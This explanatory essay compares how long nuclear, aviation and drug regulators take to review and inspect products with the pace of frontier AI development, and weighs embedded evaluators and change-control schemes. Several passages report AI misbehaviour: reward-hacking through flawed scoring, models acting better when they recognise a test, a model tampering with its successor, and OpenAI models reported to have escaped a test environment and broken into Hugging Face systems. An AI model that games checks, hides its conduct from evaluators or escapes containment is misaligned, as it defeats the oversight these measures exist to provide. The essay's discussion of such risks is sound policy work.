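# Regulatory Review Times and the Pace of AI Model Development

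## What is being compared: a regulator's review and a developer's training runs

Governments oversee dangerous technologies partly by examining them. An aviation authority checks the design of a new airliner before it may carry passengers, a medicines agency reviews trial results before a company may sell a drug, and inspectors visit nuclear plants while the reactors run. Such examinations can take months or years. They work best when what is being examined stays roughly the same meanwhile, as aircraft, drugs and reactors mostly do.

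AI models change faster. A developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) keeps adjusting a model before and after its release, and often uses it internally in the meantime. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes internal systems that change continuously as staff retrain models, build them into new workflows and give them different tools and permissions. An outsider who spends three months examining such a system may accurately describe a version that no longer exists. One proposal is to place the examiner inside the company permanently. Whether that would help depends largely on the kind of examination.

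### Licensing, approving changes, inspecting

"Regulatory review" can mean at least three different acts.

A regulator licenses a design before the product goes into general use. It decides whether the product, as the applicant describes and tests it, is safe enough, and if so, it usually issues a licence or certificate. The approved and documented state of the product becomes the baseline against which the regulator judges later changes. Without this baseline, an examiner who inspects the product cannot tell what has changed.

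Approving a change is a narrower job. When a manufacturer wants to swap a part in an aircraft or make a drug tablet in a different factory, the regulator has to decide whether the earlier safety finding still holds. Many changes are trivial, but not all, so somebody has to sort them. For AI, a material change is a change to a model or its safeguards large enough that an earlier safety finding may no longer hold. This definition is awkward to apply because somebody has to decide whether a change needs review before anyone has reviewed it.

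Inspectors examine how people run an operation, including whether staff follow procedures and whether alarms work. They usually produce a list of faults to correct. The time between one inspection and the next is the inspection interval. At some sites the interval nearly disappears because the regulator employs resident inspectors, government officials permanently based at the regulated site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps them at nuclear power plants. Even there, an official may not look at a particular valve or logbook for a long time.

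Reviewing a new reactor design, which might take a regulator years, is a different act from updating a chatbot, which might take a developer weeks, so the difference in time does not show that oversight is hopeless. A short retraining of an existing model is more like changing an aircraft part than building a new aircraft, and a developer's daily use of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) is more like running a plant.

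Proposals for AI have borrowed from all of these. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for deploying the most capable models and perhaps for developing them. It also calls for developers to repeat risk assessments when significant new information emerges after release, and considers giving a supervisory authority the power to find and punish non-compliance. So far, AI has mostly had something like a design review without the licence, in which an outside group tests a nearly finished model and the developer decides what to do about the results.

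### One model, from pretraining to its updates

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting those numbers. The long first stage is called pretraining. According to Anderljung and colleagues, developers train the model on a large, broad body of text and computer code, usually starting with the objective of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody specifies in advance everything the model will be able to do, so dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and developers can miss them. This is a large part of the case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

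During the run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can recover from a hardware failure, measure progress or branch off in a new direction. "The model" is therefore a series of related copies, and an examiner's test result describes the copy that was tested. At this stage, an outsider could look at the plan for the run, the training data and the intermediate checkpoints. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed risk assessment before pretraining among the stricter standards that frontier models might warrant, and called such practices nascent.

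After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means giving it further, usually short, rounds of training to change its behaviour. They do this so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests, uses tools or gets better at hard tasks. In one common method, reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring can be flawed, and if a model gets a high score by cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat again.

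What an outsider would need to see here is different from what a tester of finished models sees. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive or undermine the people in charge of them, sets this out in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence in order to go on safely:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls.
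- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion if it occurred.

A tester who has only the finished model can partly check the claim about tests. Checking the claim about training requires the tasks and scoring rules, and checking the claim about work inside the company requires logs. The developer holds both sets of records.

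That work inside the company is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. Charnock and colleagues include internal testing, along with using models to write code, run experiments, and train, evaluate or monitor other models. When models are used to train, evaluate or monitor other models, an unreliable model may be helping to check its own successor. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research warns that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal deployment, often long before release. It gives the example of a model that tries to tamper with its replacement.

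An outsider studying internal deployment would examine permissions, monitoring systems and records of what agents did, as well as the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried a version of this with four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents working inside those companies during one month.

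To release a model, the developer chooses a checkpoint, adds safeguards such as filters and usage monitoring, and offers the result through an app or a programming interface. A pre-release review is an outside examination that finishes before the public gets the model. Charnock and colleagues report that most third-party evaluations have involved testing checkpoints through a programming interface, and Apollo Research adds that until recently this testing often happened shortly before release, on the final checkpoint. Apollo sees a further difficulty in evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, because the model may then behave better than it would elsewhere.

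After release, a developer may fine-tune a model again, replace a filter or connect the model to new tools. Some of these changes can alter the model's risk without altering its parameters, such as giving a model that could only write text the ability to browse the internet. The definition of a material change therefore has to cover the model's safeguards and surroundings as well as the model itself. Anderljung and colleagues also noted that a released model's assessed risk can change even if the developer does nothing, because people discover new ways to enhance it.

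The stages also overlap. While the public uses one model, the developer may be using a newer one internally and pretraining a third. An outsider could not see the whole process by visiting on any single date. This is the basic argument for embedded evaluators, who are independent, non-government assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. Like resident inspectors, they work on site, but they have no government authority unless a law or contract gives it to them.

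### The pacing problem

Lawyers and policy researchers call the general difficulty the pacing problem. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) defines it as the notion that laws and regulations are increasingly unable to keep up with innovation. The essay relates it to a dilemma named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Society can still steer a technology early in its life but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily.

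Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) traces the pacing problem to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote about it in 2011, and uses the European Union's AI Act as an example. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and negotiators were still arguing over how to treat the most capable models in the last weeks of talks in December 2023.

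Some writers doubt that the gap is so wide, or that closing it should be the priority. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* points to more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection powers and court cases. It treats a new statute as only one way to govern, and often the least efficient in a fast-moving industry. The law journal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that the response to technology is a larger danger than the technology itself. It warns that hurried lawmakers may discard the law's durability (the same rules apply over time) and generality (they apply to everyone).

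These objections are strongest against the rush to write new rules. They apply less to lag that affects examiners more than legislators. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) defines the pacing problem as innovation outstripping regulatory *capacity*, and capacity includes staff, expertise and time. A country could have an excellent, up-to-date AI law and still have examiners who report on a model that has already been replaced. The worry about generality still applies, though, because a permanent team that decides case by case what to ask of one company is very far from a general rule.

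Emborg sees two possible remedies: speeding up oversight, or slowing down the development or deployment of the technology. Her suggestions for faster oversight include letting the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses without a full legislative procedure. They also include a strong central AI office that stays in close contact with developers and can make binding decisions and, in an emergency, order interim measures. This may reduce democratic legitimacy, since officials would take over some decisions from elected bodies. Industry and politicians resist slowing development more strongly, and often dismiss it as impossible or bad strategy. Emborg thinks it is a mistake to rule it out, and notes that the two remedies are compatible.

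Marchant prefers soft law for AI, meaning guidelines and commitments that no court enforces. Soft law is quick to make and revise. But in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant concedes that guidelines work better when companies have an incentive to follow them, and that companies are harder to persuade when the guidelines hurt their profits. A voluntary promise to admit evaluators becomes harder to keep if the evaluators find a reason to delay a product.

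Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants both remedies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators, who would assess training pipelines as well as completed models, and that the industry also slow the rate at which models gain capabilities. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that the extra time would now be well spent. Embedding evaluators is easier because a company can do it on its own, and Anthropic immediately committed to it. An industry-wide slowdown needs rivals to coordinate and, for some forms of coordination, government support. Evaluators may well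 be in place first and have to work for some time without the slower pace that was meant to accompany them.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the autumn, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outsiders employee-like access. METR's team had begun to receive it by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the OpenAI pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the original promise.

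### What presence can shorten

Suppose that a developer makes a change that creates a danger. Some time passes before anyone outside learns of it. The outsider then needs review time, which runs from receiving the information to reaching a finding. After that comes response time, from the finding to a correction or a stop. The total delay is the sum:

total delay = wait for information + review time + response time

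Suppose inspectors come every 90 days and changes happen at random moments. The average wait is 45 days, and 30 days of review and 15 days of response bring the total to 90. If an on-site evaluator instead hears of every change the day it happens, the wait drops to nearly zero and the total to about 45 days. That is soon enough to correct each change before the next if the developer makes a material change every 60 days. If it makes one every 20 days, two more arrive before anyone has corrected the first.

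An evaluator's presence directly affects only the wait. It may also help with the rest, since Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who already know the systems and have legal agreements and working access to investigate incidents faster than newcomers would. But running tests and reading transcripts still take time. METR's pilot examined a month that ended on 16 March 2026, and the report came out in May. Evaluators have even less control over response time, because someone with authority over the model has to act.

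The other way to deal with a slow review is to make the developer wait for it. A hold point is a step, such as the start of internal deployment, that may not begin until a named party has agreed. A slow review then delays the developer, whereas otherwise the change would go ahead and the public would bear the risk until the review was done. This applies the slower-development remedy to one step at one company.

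The question is whether an outside party with a permanent place inside a developer can reach a finding and get the problem corrected before the next material change makes the finding out of date. If it cannot, a second question is whether anything obliges the developer to wait. The answers may depend on the kind of finding. A measurement of what one checkpoint can do loses much of its value when a more capable checkpoint replaces it. But a fault in the system that monitors internal agents may persist through several generations of models, so it could still be worth fixing even if an evaluator takes three months to find it.

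## How long reviews and inspections take in nuclear power, aviation and medicines

In all three industries, companies cannot proceed without a regulator's approval, which can take years. Officials spend only part of that time on reviews and inspections. The rest goes to the applicant's own tests, its replies to questions, public hearings and queues. Hiring more reviewers would shorten only some of these.

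### What the nuclear clock measures

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States can apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for a combined licence that covers both. With only a construction permit, it may build the plant but not load fuel.

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set binding deadlines of at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. Under the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the clock starts at the first required step and pauses only if the applicant fails to do its part. Caps on the NRC's hourly fees for applicants are meant to enforce the deadlines. The law firm Pillsbury compares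 the 18-month limit with a 25-month deadline Congress set in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

The NRC has adopted the 18-month figure but measures it differently. According to the NRC, the period starts after the acceptance review, in which staff check that an application is complete enough to examine. It ends when staff issue their final safety evaluation, before the final decision. The agency has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a future rule, so for now the 18 months is a goal for one part of the process. The fee caps, however, have applied since 17 August 2026 under the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

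Reviews of changes to an operating plant's licence have shorter time goals. The goal is 12 months for most amendments, seven for some changes that follow an industry-wide template, six for a small power increase justified by more accurate measurement, and one for an emergency amendment.

### One reactor permit, from first talks to decision

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, wants to build a small reactor at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge in Tennessee. On the NRC's older schedule, Utility Dive reported, the review of the construction permit could have run into 2028, and an operating licence could then have taken up to 36 months more. The permit came much sooner. The dates in the NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application* and in World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) give roughly this breakdown:

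- Talks before the application took 38 months, from February 2022 to April 2025.
- Submission and the acceptance review took about two months, until 9 July 2025.
- The staff's safety review took almost 12 months, until the end of June 2026.
- The public hearing and the final decision took another three months, until the end of September 2026.

The NRC calls this a 14-month review, which is accurate if counted from acceptance to permit. The whole process took more than four and a half years from the first talks. TVA already held an early site permit, so the NRC had examined the site's suitability before those talks began.

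The staff's work was fairly modest by comparison. The NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2025) estimated 25,000 staff hours, excluding the hearing. In *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status* (2026), the project manager, Vivanco, lowered the estimate to 16,500 hours. At 1,800 hours per person per year, this is about nine people working full time for a year, plus $1.4 million of contractor help.

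Eighteen people probably could not have finished the review in six months. Under the original schedule, staff would draft their evaluation and identify missing information by February 2026, but would not have a version without open questions until October. About half of the planned review time was therefore for filling those gaps. During that time TVA had to answer questions and support technical audits, and the NRC warned that late answers could delay the whole review. A bigger team might have found the gaps sooner, but TVA's engineers would still have needed time to fill them.

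### Where the NRC has saved time

Several other recent reviews also finished early, as Clinch River did. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* compares their planned and actual times, and shows that they saved time in different ways.

The safety review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming took 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. But the NRC used only 11% fewer resources than it had estimated, which suggests that staff did most of the planned work in less time. The review of Hermes 2, a pair of test reactors designed by Kairos Power, took 10 months instead of 14 and used 43% fewer resources than estimated. Staff could reuse environmental information from their review of the earlier Hermes 1, which reduced the amount of work. This may be the more encouraging result for anyone who has to review a series of AI models.

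Some of the work now also takes place before the review clock starts. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* describes years of preparation with the NRC before TerraPower applied in March 2024. Such preparation is voluntary, so even the stricter clock in Trump's order would apparently not count it. It can help an applicant learn early what evidence it will need, but it also makes official review times a poor guide to how long a newcomer should expect to wait.

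The NRC is now trying to shorten the hearings too. Federal law requires a hearing for certain licences even if nobody objects, but Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) points out that the statute does not prescribe the format. Commissioners used to hold these hearings under semi-formal procedures near the end of the process, and they have simplified them.

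Contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application, often took years. Under a rule that the NRC finished in October 2026, most should take about a year and the simplest about six months. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that hearings will start as soon as practicable after the agency admits a disputed issue, instead of waiting for the technical review to end. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that past hearings sometimes became long disputes over issues with little bearing on safety or the environment. Still, opponents need time to read the application and answer the other side. Holding the hearing during the technical review saves months without reducing that time, though opponents may have to argue before they see the staff's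 final conclusions.

Other questions can be answered only once a reactor is working. The Clinch River design relies on natural circulation, where temperature differences move the cooling water without pumps. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, found the design complete enough for a construction permit. But it wanted later tests to confirm that the circulation is stable, especially at start-up and low power, according to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026). Extra staff could not have run those tests in 2026. The two-stage licence deals with this by letting construction begin on a preliminary design and requiring a second approval before operation.

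Factors other than the permit can also delay a project. The chemical company Dow applied in March 2025 to build four small reactors at Long Mott in Texas, and received its permit in November 2026, but has not yet decided whether to build them. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the reactors would start up in the early 2030s if Dow goes ahead.

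### Do the deadlines weaken nuclear review?

Critics of the 2025 reforms worry about political control as well as haste. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that the White House has eroded the NRC's independence by putting the agency's rulemaking under the president's budget office and then demanding shorter timelines. The institute also objects to the NRC having to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits. It says both departments lack relevant experience in setting such limits and have reasons to speed up AI adoption, which needs a great deal of electricity.

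The White House replies that slow review also does harm. By its count, only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. It accuses the agency of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the pollution from other sources of power, and of profiting from long reviews by charging by the hour. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the agency by saying that it can carry out rigorous reviews on predictable schedules. The agency also says that the new hearing rule leaves the safety standards for a licence unchanged.

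The early finishes show that the NRC can work faster, and it had already finished both Hermes permit reviews ahead of schedule before Trump's order. It is harder to know whether the faster reviews are as good. None of the commercial plants that received permits in 2026 is running, so there is no operating record to check.

The critics' best argument may be about reviews that go badly. Trump told the NRC not to extend deadlines except for an applicant's failure. Suppose a reviewer finds a difficult technical problem in month 17, and the applicant has answered every question on time. The NRC could still refuse the licence, but it would be awkward to refuse a diligent applicant because the NRC's own staff need another three months. It would be easier to approve the design and leave the problem for later. That can be reasonable for a construction permit, because the operating licence is still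 to come, but it would be much riskier at the last hold point.

The NRC is also asking for less outside advice under a November 2026 rule that focuses its advisory committee on novel or safety-significant issues, in line with Trump's order. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support of the change. The change seems sensible for a tenth copy of a familiar reactor, provided someone correctly identifies which issues are new.

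### Inspections of running reactors

After a plant opens, the inspection interval starts to matter more than the review time. Two resident inspectors at each plant follow the daily work, its owner reports performance figures every quarter, and specialist teams visit to examine particular subjects. In March and April 2026 the NRC made many of those visits less frequent. The main changes appear in a memorandum by the commission's acting secretary, Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, in Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) and in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026):

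- A 175-hour engineering inspection now takes place every three years instead of every year.
- A team checks how well the plant finds and corrects its own faults every three years, with two fewer members than before.
- Three emergency-preparedness inspections move from every year to every two years.
- Inspectors examine radiation protection during each outage (a shutdown for refuelling or maintenance). Three further inspections each come round every three years, staggered so that roughly one falls in each year.
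- Cybersecurity inspections move from every two years to every three.

If a fault arises at a random time and only the engineering team would notice it, an average of 18 months now passes before the team arrives, compared with six under the yearly schedule. Resident inspectors or the plant's own engineers may find the fault first, and the new system relies more on them. Resident inspectors are to take over some of the visiting specialists' work, and the commissioners asked staff to develop training for it.

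Altogether, the changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* defends this by citing 25 years of improving performance and inspections that used many hours and found very little. Those are reasonable grounds for inspecting less, although few findings can also mean that regular inspections keep operators careful.

To check the results, the commissioners want a review of the engineering inspections after 24 months and a wider assessment, with a target date of December 2028. But the NRC has also changed how it screens findings, so inspectors will document fewer faults of very low significance. A drop in recorded findings after 2026 will therefore not show by itself that plants have become safer.

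### Aviation: years of building and testing

In aviation, the manufacturer largely sets the timetable. It asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves a design rather than an individual aircraft. They agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The manufacturer then does the work and FAA staff check it, though the FAA delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees.

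The FAA has usually estimated that certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, and that amending a certificate to cover a new version of an approved type takes three to five. It has no goal like the 18-month one for nuclear reviews. An application for an airliner expires after five years unless the manufacturer extends it or applies again, but this limit is meant to keep designs from being certified under outdated rules.

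Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the 737 MAX in January 2012. The aircraft first flew in January 2016, and the FAA certified it in March 2017, a little over five years after the application. Much of that time was spent designing and building the aircraft. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the Senate in 2019 that his staff had spent about 110,000 hours on the project and had flown or supported 297 test flights. Those hours are equivalent to about 12 people working full time from application to certification, not many more than the nine at Clinch River.

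Computer simulation can replace some tests, and earlier agreement about the evidence could save months of correspondence. Other parts of aircraft certification are harder to speed up. Test pilots need real ice and strong crosswinds, and engineers have to load and unload an airframe many thousands of times to learn how it wears out.

The 737 MAX also shows that a long review is not always thorough. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing gave an automatic flight-control function called MCAS more power to push the nose down. Some of the FAA officials responsible for the review did not learn how much MCAS had changed, so even after years of review, part of their finding described an earlier version. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

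Inspections continue throughout an aircraft's life, although mechanics, not government officials, do most of them. Most small private aircraft in the United States need an inspection every year. Airlines follow FAA-approved maintenance programmes, with light checks every few weeks or months and, every several years, heavy checks in which mechanics open up much of the aircraft. FAA inspectors check a sample of this work.

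### Medicines: a short review after long trials

A US drug developer meets its first hold point before it gives a new drug to people. It sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, a plan for the trial and details of how it makes the drug. It must then wait 30 days, after which the trial may begin unless the FDA has objected. Unlike a slow nuclear review, a slow FDA review at this stage does not delay the applicant, but the FDA loses the chance to object before the trial starts. It can still halt the trial later.

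The trials usually take years, and the developer applies to sell the drug only after they end. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA first has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then aims to act within 10 months on a standard application, or within six on a priority one, which is for a drug that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The company therefore waits about 12 or eight months from submission. If the active ingredient is already on the market, the 10 or six months run from the day the FDA receives the application. The FDA agreed to these goals for 90% of applications in return for fees from the industry.

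A review can also run longer or start again. A large new batch of data may add three months. If the FDA finds serious gaps, it declines to approve the drug and lists what is missing. A new review period of two or six months starts when the company sends a full reply, which may come years later if the company has to run another trial.

The Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech shows how much faster the process can be in an emergency. The companies began the large final stage of their trial in July 2020 and asked for emergency authorisation on 20 November. The FDA granted it three weeks later. Full approval followed in August 2021, 97 days after the companies completed their application for it. But the FDA had required that at least half of the trial participants be followed for two months after their last dose to check for side effects, and adding reviewers could not shorten that period.

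Since 2025 the FDA has tried to make very fast reviews more common. Its national priority voucher, announced in June 2025, offers selected companies a decision in one to two months. Companies must submit the manufacturing section and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so part of the time saved comes from starting the review earlier, much as in nuclear licensing. In November 2025 the agency's leaders also described a route for treatments tailored to very few patients, for whom an ordinary randomised trial may be impossible. This route accepts a different kind of evidence, which might save years, but doctors would know less about the treatment when they first used it.

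Until 2012, US law required the FDA to inspect domestic drug factories at least every two years. The FDA now decides which drug factories to inspect and when according to risk, taking into account a factory's record, its products and the time since its last inspection.

| Object reviewed | Official goal | Time actually taken | Inspection interval | What must stay fixed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
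| New reactor: construction permit | 18 months from acceptance to the final safety evaluation | Clinch River: almost 12 months to the safety evaluation, and 14 to the permit | Once running: residents on site, with specialist visits mostly every one to three years | The site and the main features of the preliminary design |
| Airliner: amended type certificate | No fixed deadline; the application expires after five years unless extended | Boeing 737 MAX: five years and two months | Weeks to several years, under the airline's approved maintenance programme | The version of each system that the manufacturer tests and the FAA assesses |
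| New drug: first human trial | 30 days to object | 30 days, or longer if the FDA objects | No fixed interval; the FDA inspects some trial sites | The drug, the doses and the trial plan |
| New drug: permission to sell | 10 months, or six for priority drugs, usually after a 60-day check | Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine: 97 days from the completed application | Factories: according to risk, with no fixed interval | The ingredients, the dose and the manufacturing process |

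## How older regulators let approved products change

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines sort changes to approved products by risk. A company needs permission for some changes, notifies the regulator of others, and only keeps a record of the rest. If every change needed a full review, regulators would have little time for other work, and companies would put off changes that make their products safer.

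The company usually does the first sorting because it learns of the change first. This saves a lot of time, but it only works if the company sorts honestly and competently, or if somebody would notice when it didn't.

### Reactors: the operator decides first

The nuclear scheme is section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations). It lets a plant's operator make a change without asking the NRC, unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria.

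The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report. This long document describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents that engineers have analysed, and the methods they used. An engineer who wants to replace a pump first checks whether the change affects what the equipment is designed to do, how staff control it, or the analysis showing that it will work. If so, the engineer goes through the criteria. The operator must get a licence amendment before making any change that would:

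- raise, by more than a minimal amount, the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the report already covers
- raise, by more than a minimal amount, the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
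- depart from the report's methods of analysis, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that use

If none of these applies, the operator writes down why the change needs no amendment and goes ahead. It then briefly describes the change in a report to the NRC, due at least every 24 months. The agency's head office may therefore first read about a change nearly two years after it happened, although resident inspectors can look at the records sooner. If the change does need an amendment, the operator may have to wait a year for it.

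An operator also measures each new change against the plant as already modified under the rule. Ten increases in risk could therefore each be minimal but add up to more than a minimal increase.

Deciding what counts as minimal takes judgement. The NRC wrote the present criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the older ones inconsistently, according to its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. A faulty change can also escape full review. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant around 2010 and concluded that the replacement as a whole did not need a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and engineers then found unexpected wear in thousands of other tubes. The plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general later found that its inspectors had missed an opportunity to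 question Edison's evaluation. A full licence review might also have missed the design fault, but it would have required the NRC to look for one.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the rule. Operators could show that a change makes accidents or malfunctions at most minimally more likely by using calculated probabilities of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. They would have to use a risk model the agency had already accepted, and preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of protection.

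The other part of the proposal may matter more for AI. At present, an operator that wants better software for its safety calculations often needs an amendment. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve the operator's process for checking such software, and the operator could then switch methods on its own. The agency does not think one generic process would be enough, so it would approve a tailored process for each method of analysis. It has also asked the public whether the new approach would work for facilities that use digital systems. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). The rule was apparently still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under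 Trump's order.

### Medicines: four routes

Drug companies have more routes to choose from than reactor operators. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* in the eCFR (an NDA is a new drug application) sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency:

- If the potential is substantial, the company needs the FDA's approval before it distributes the changed drug. Examples include a new formulation or a different method of sterilisation.
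- If the potential is moderate, the company notifies the FDA and waits 30 days. It may then go ahead unless the FDA has told it that the change needs approval or that information is missing.
- For certain moderate changes, the company may go ahead as soon as the FDA receives the notice. It can add a stronger warning to the label this way, or a stricter quality test.
- If the potential is minimal, the company describes the change in its next annual report. An example is replacing a machine with another of the same design.

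Whichever route it takes, the company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing any drug made with it. If the FDA later rejects a change already in use, it may order the company to stop distributing the drug.

Under the 30-day route, a change goes ahead unless FDA staff act within a month, so the regulator has to move quickly. The immediate route is sensible for a different reason. It covers changes that add precautions, and delaying those benefits no one.

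For one common type of application, the rule also defines when a changed drug counts as a different drug. A new active ingredient, for instance, requires a new application. AI regulators would need an equivalent, because otherwise a developer could turn one model into its successor through a series of updates without ever applying for approval.

A company can also ask the FDA to approve a protocol in advance. The protocol names a type of manufacturing change, the tests the company will run and the results it must get. Changes of that type may then qualify for a lighter route.

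### Approving software updates in advance

The FDA has extended this idea to medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for disease in scans. Manufacturers can improve this software by retraining it on new data, but each significant update might require a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can make the changes the plan covers without applying again. Some changes outside the plan still require a new submission.

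The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain:

- a detailed description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for managing the data, retraining the software, evaluating its performance and rolling out the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

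The plan should also connect each change to the part of the protocol that would test it. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, have updated it in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* explains the conditions. The new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease in people who have it and ruling it out in people who do not. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. They also compared it with the previous version in different groups of patients, to check that it had not become worse for any group.

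Most manufacturers do not yet have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 17%. The proportion is probably lower among all authorised AI devices, since many predate the wide use of plans. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the total number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,247 by mid-2025. Plans may be rare partly because a company has to know its future changes well enough to describe them.

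### Aviation: the manufacturer's staff make the findings

Aircraft manufacturers also sort changes into minor and major ones. Minor changes have no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength and reliability. But much of the time saved in aviation comes from the FAA authorising a unit inside the manufacturer to act on its behalf. The unit's employees decide whether designs and test results comply with the rules, while FAA staff supervise the unit and make some decisions themselves. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 people at the time of the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself.

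The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX project went on. It initially gave Boeing's unit responsibility for 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, according to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 the unit was responsible for 79 of 91 plans.

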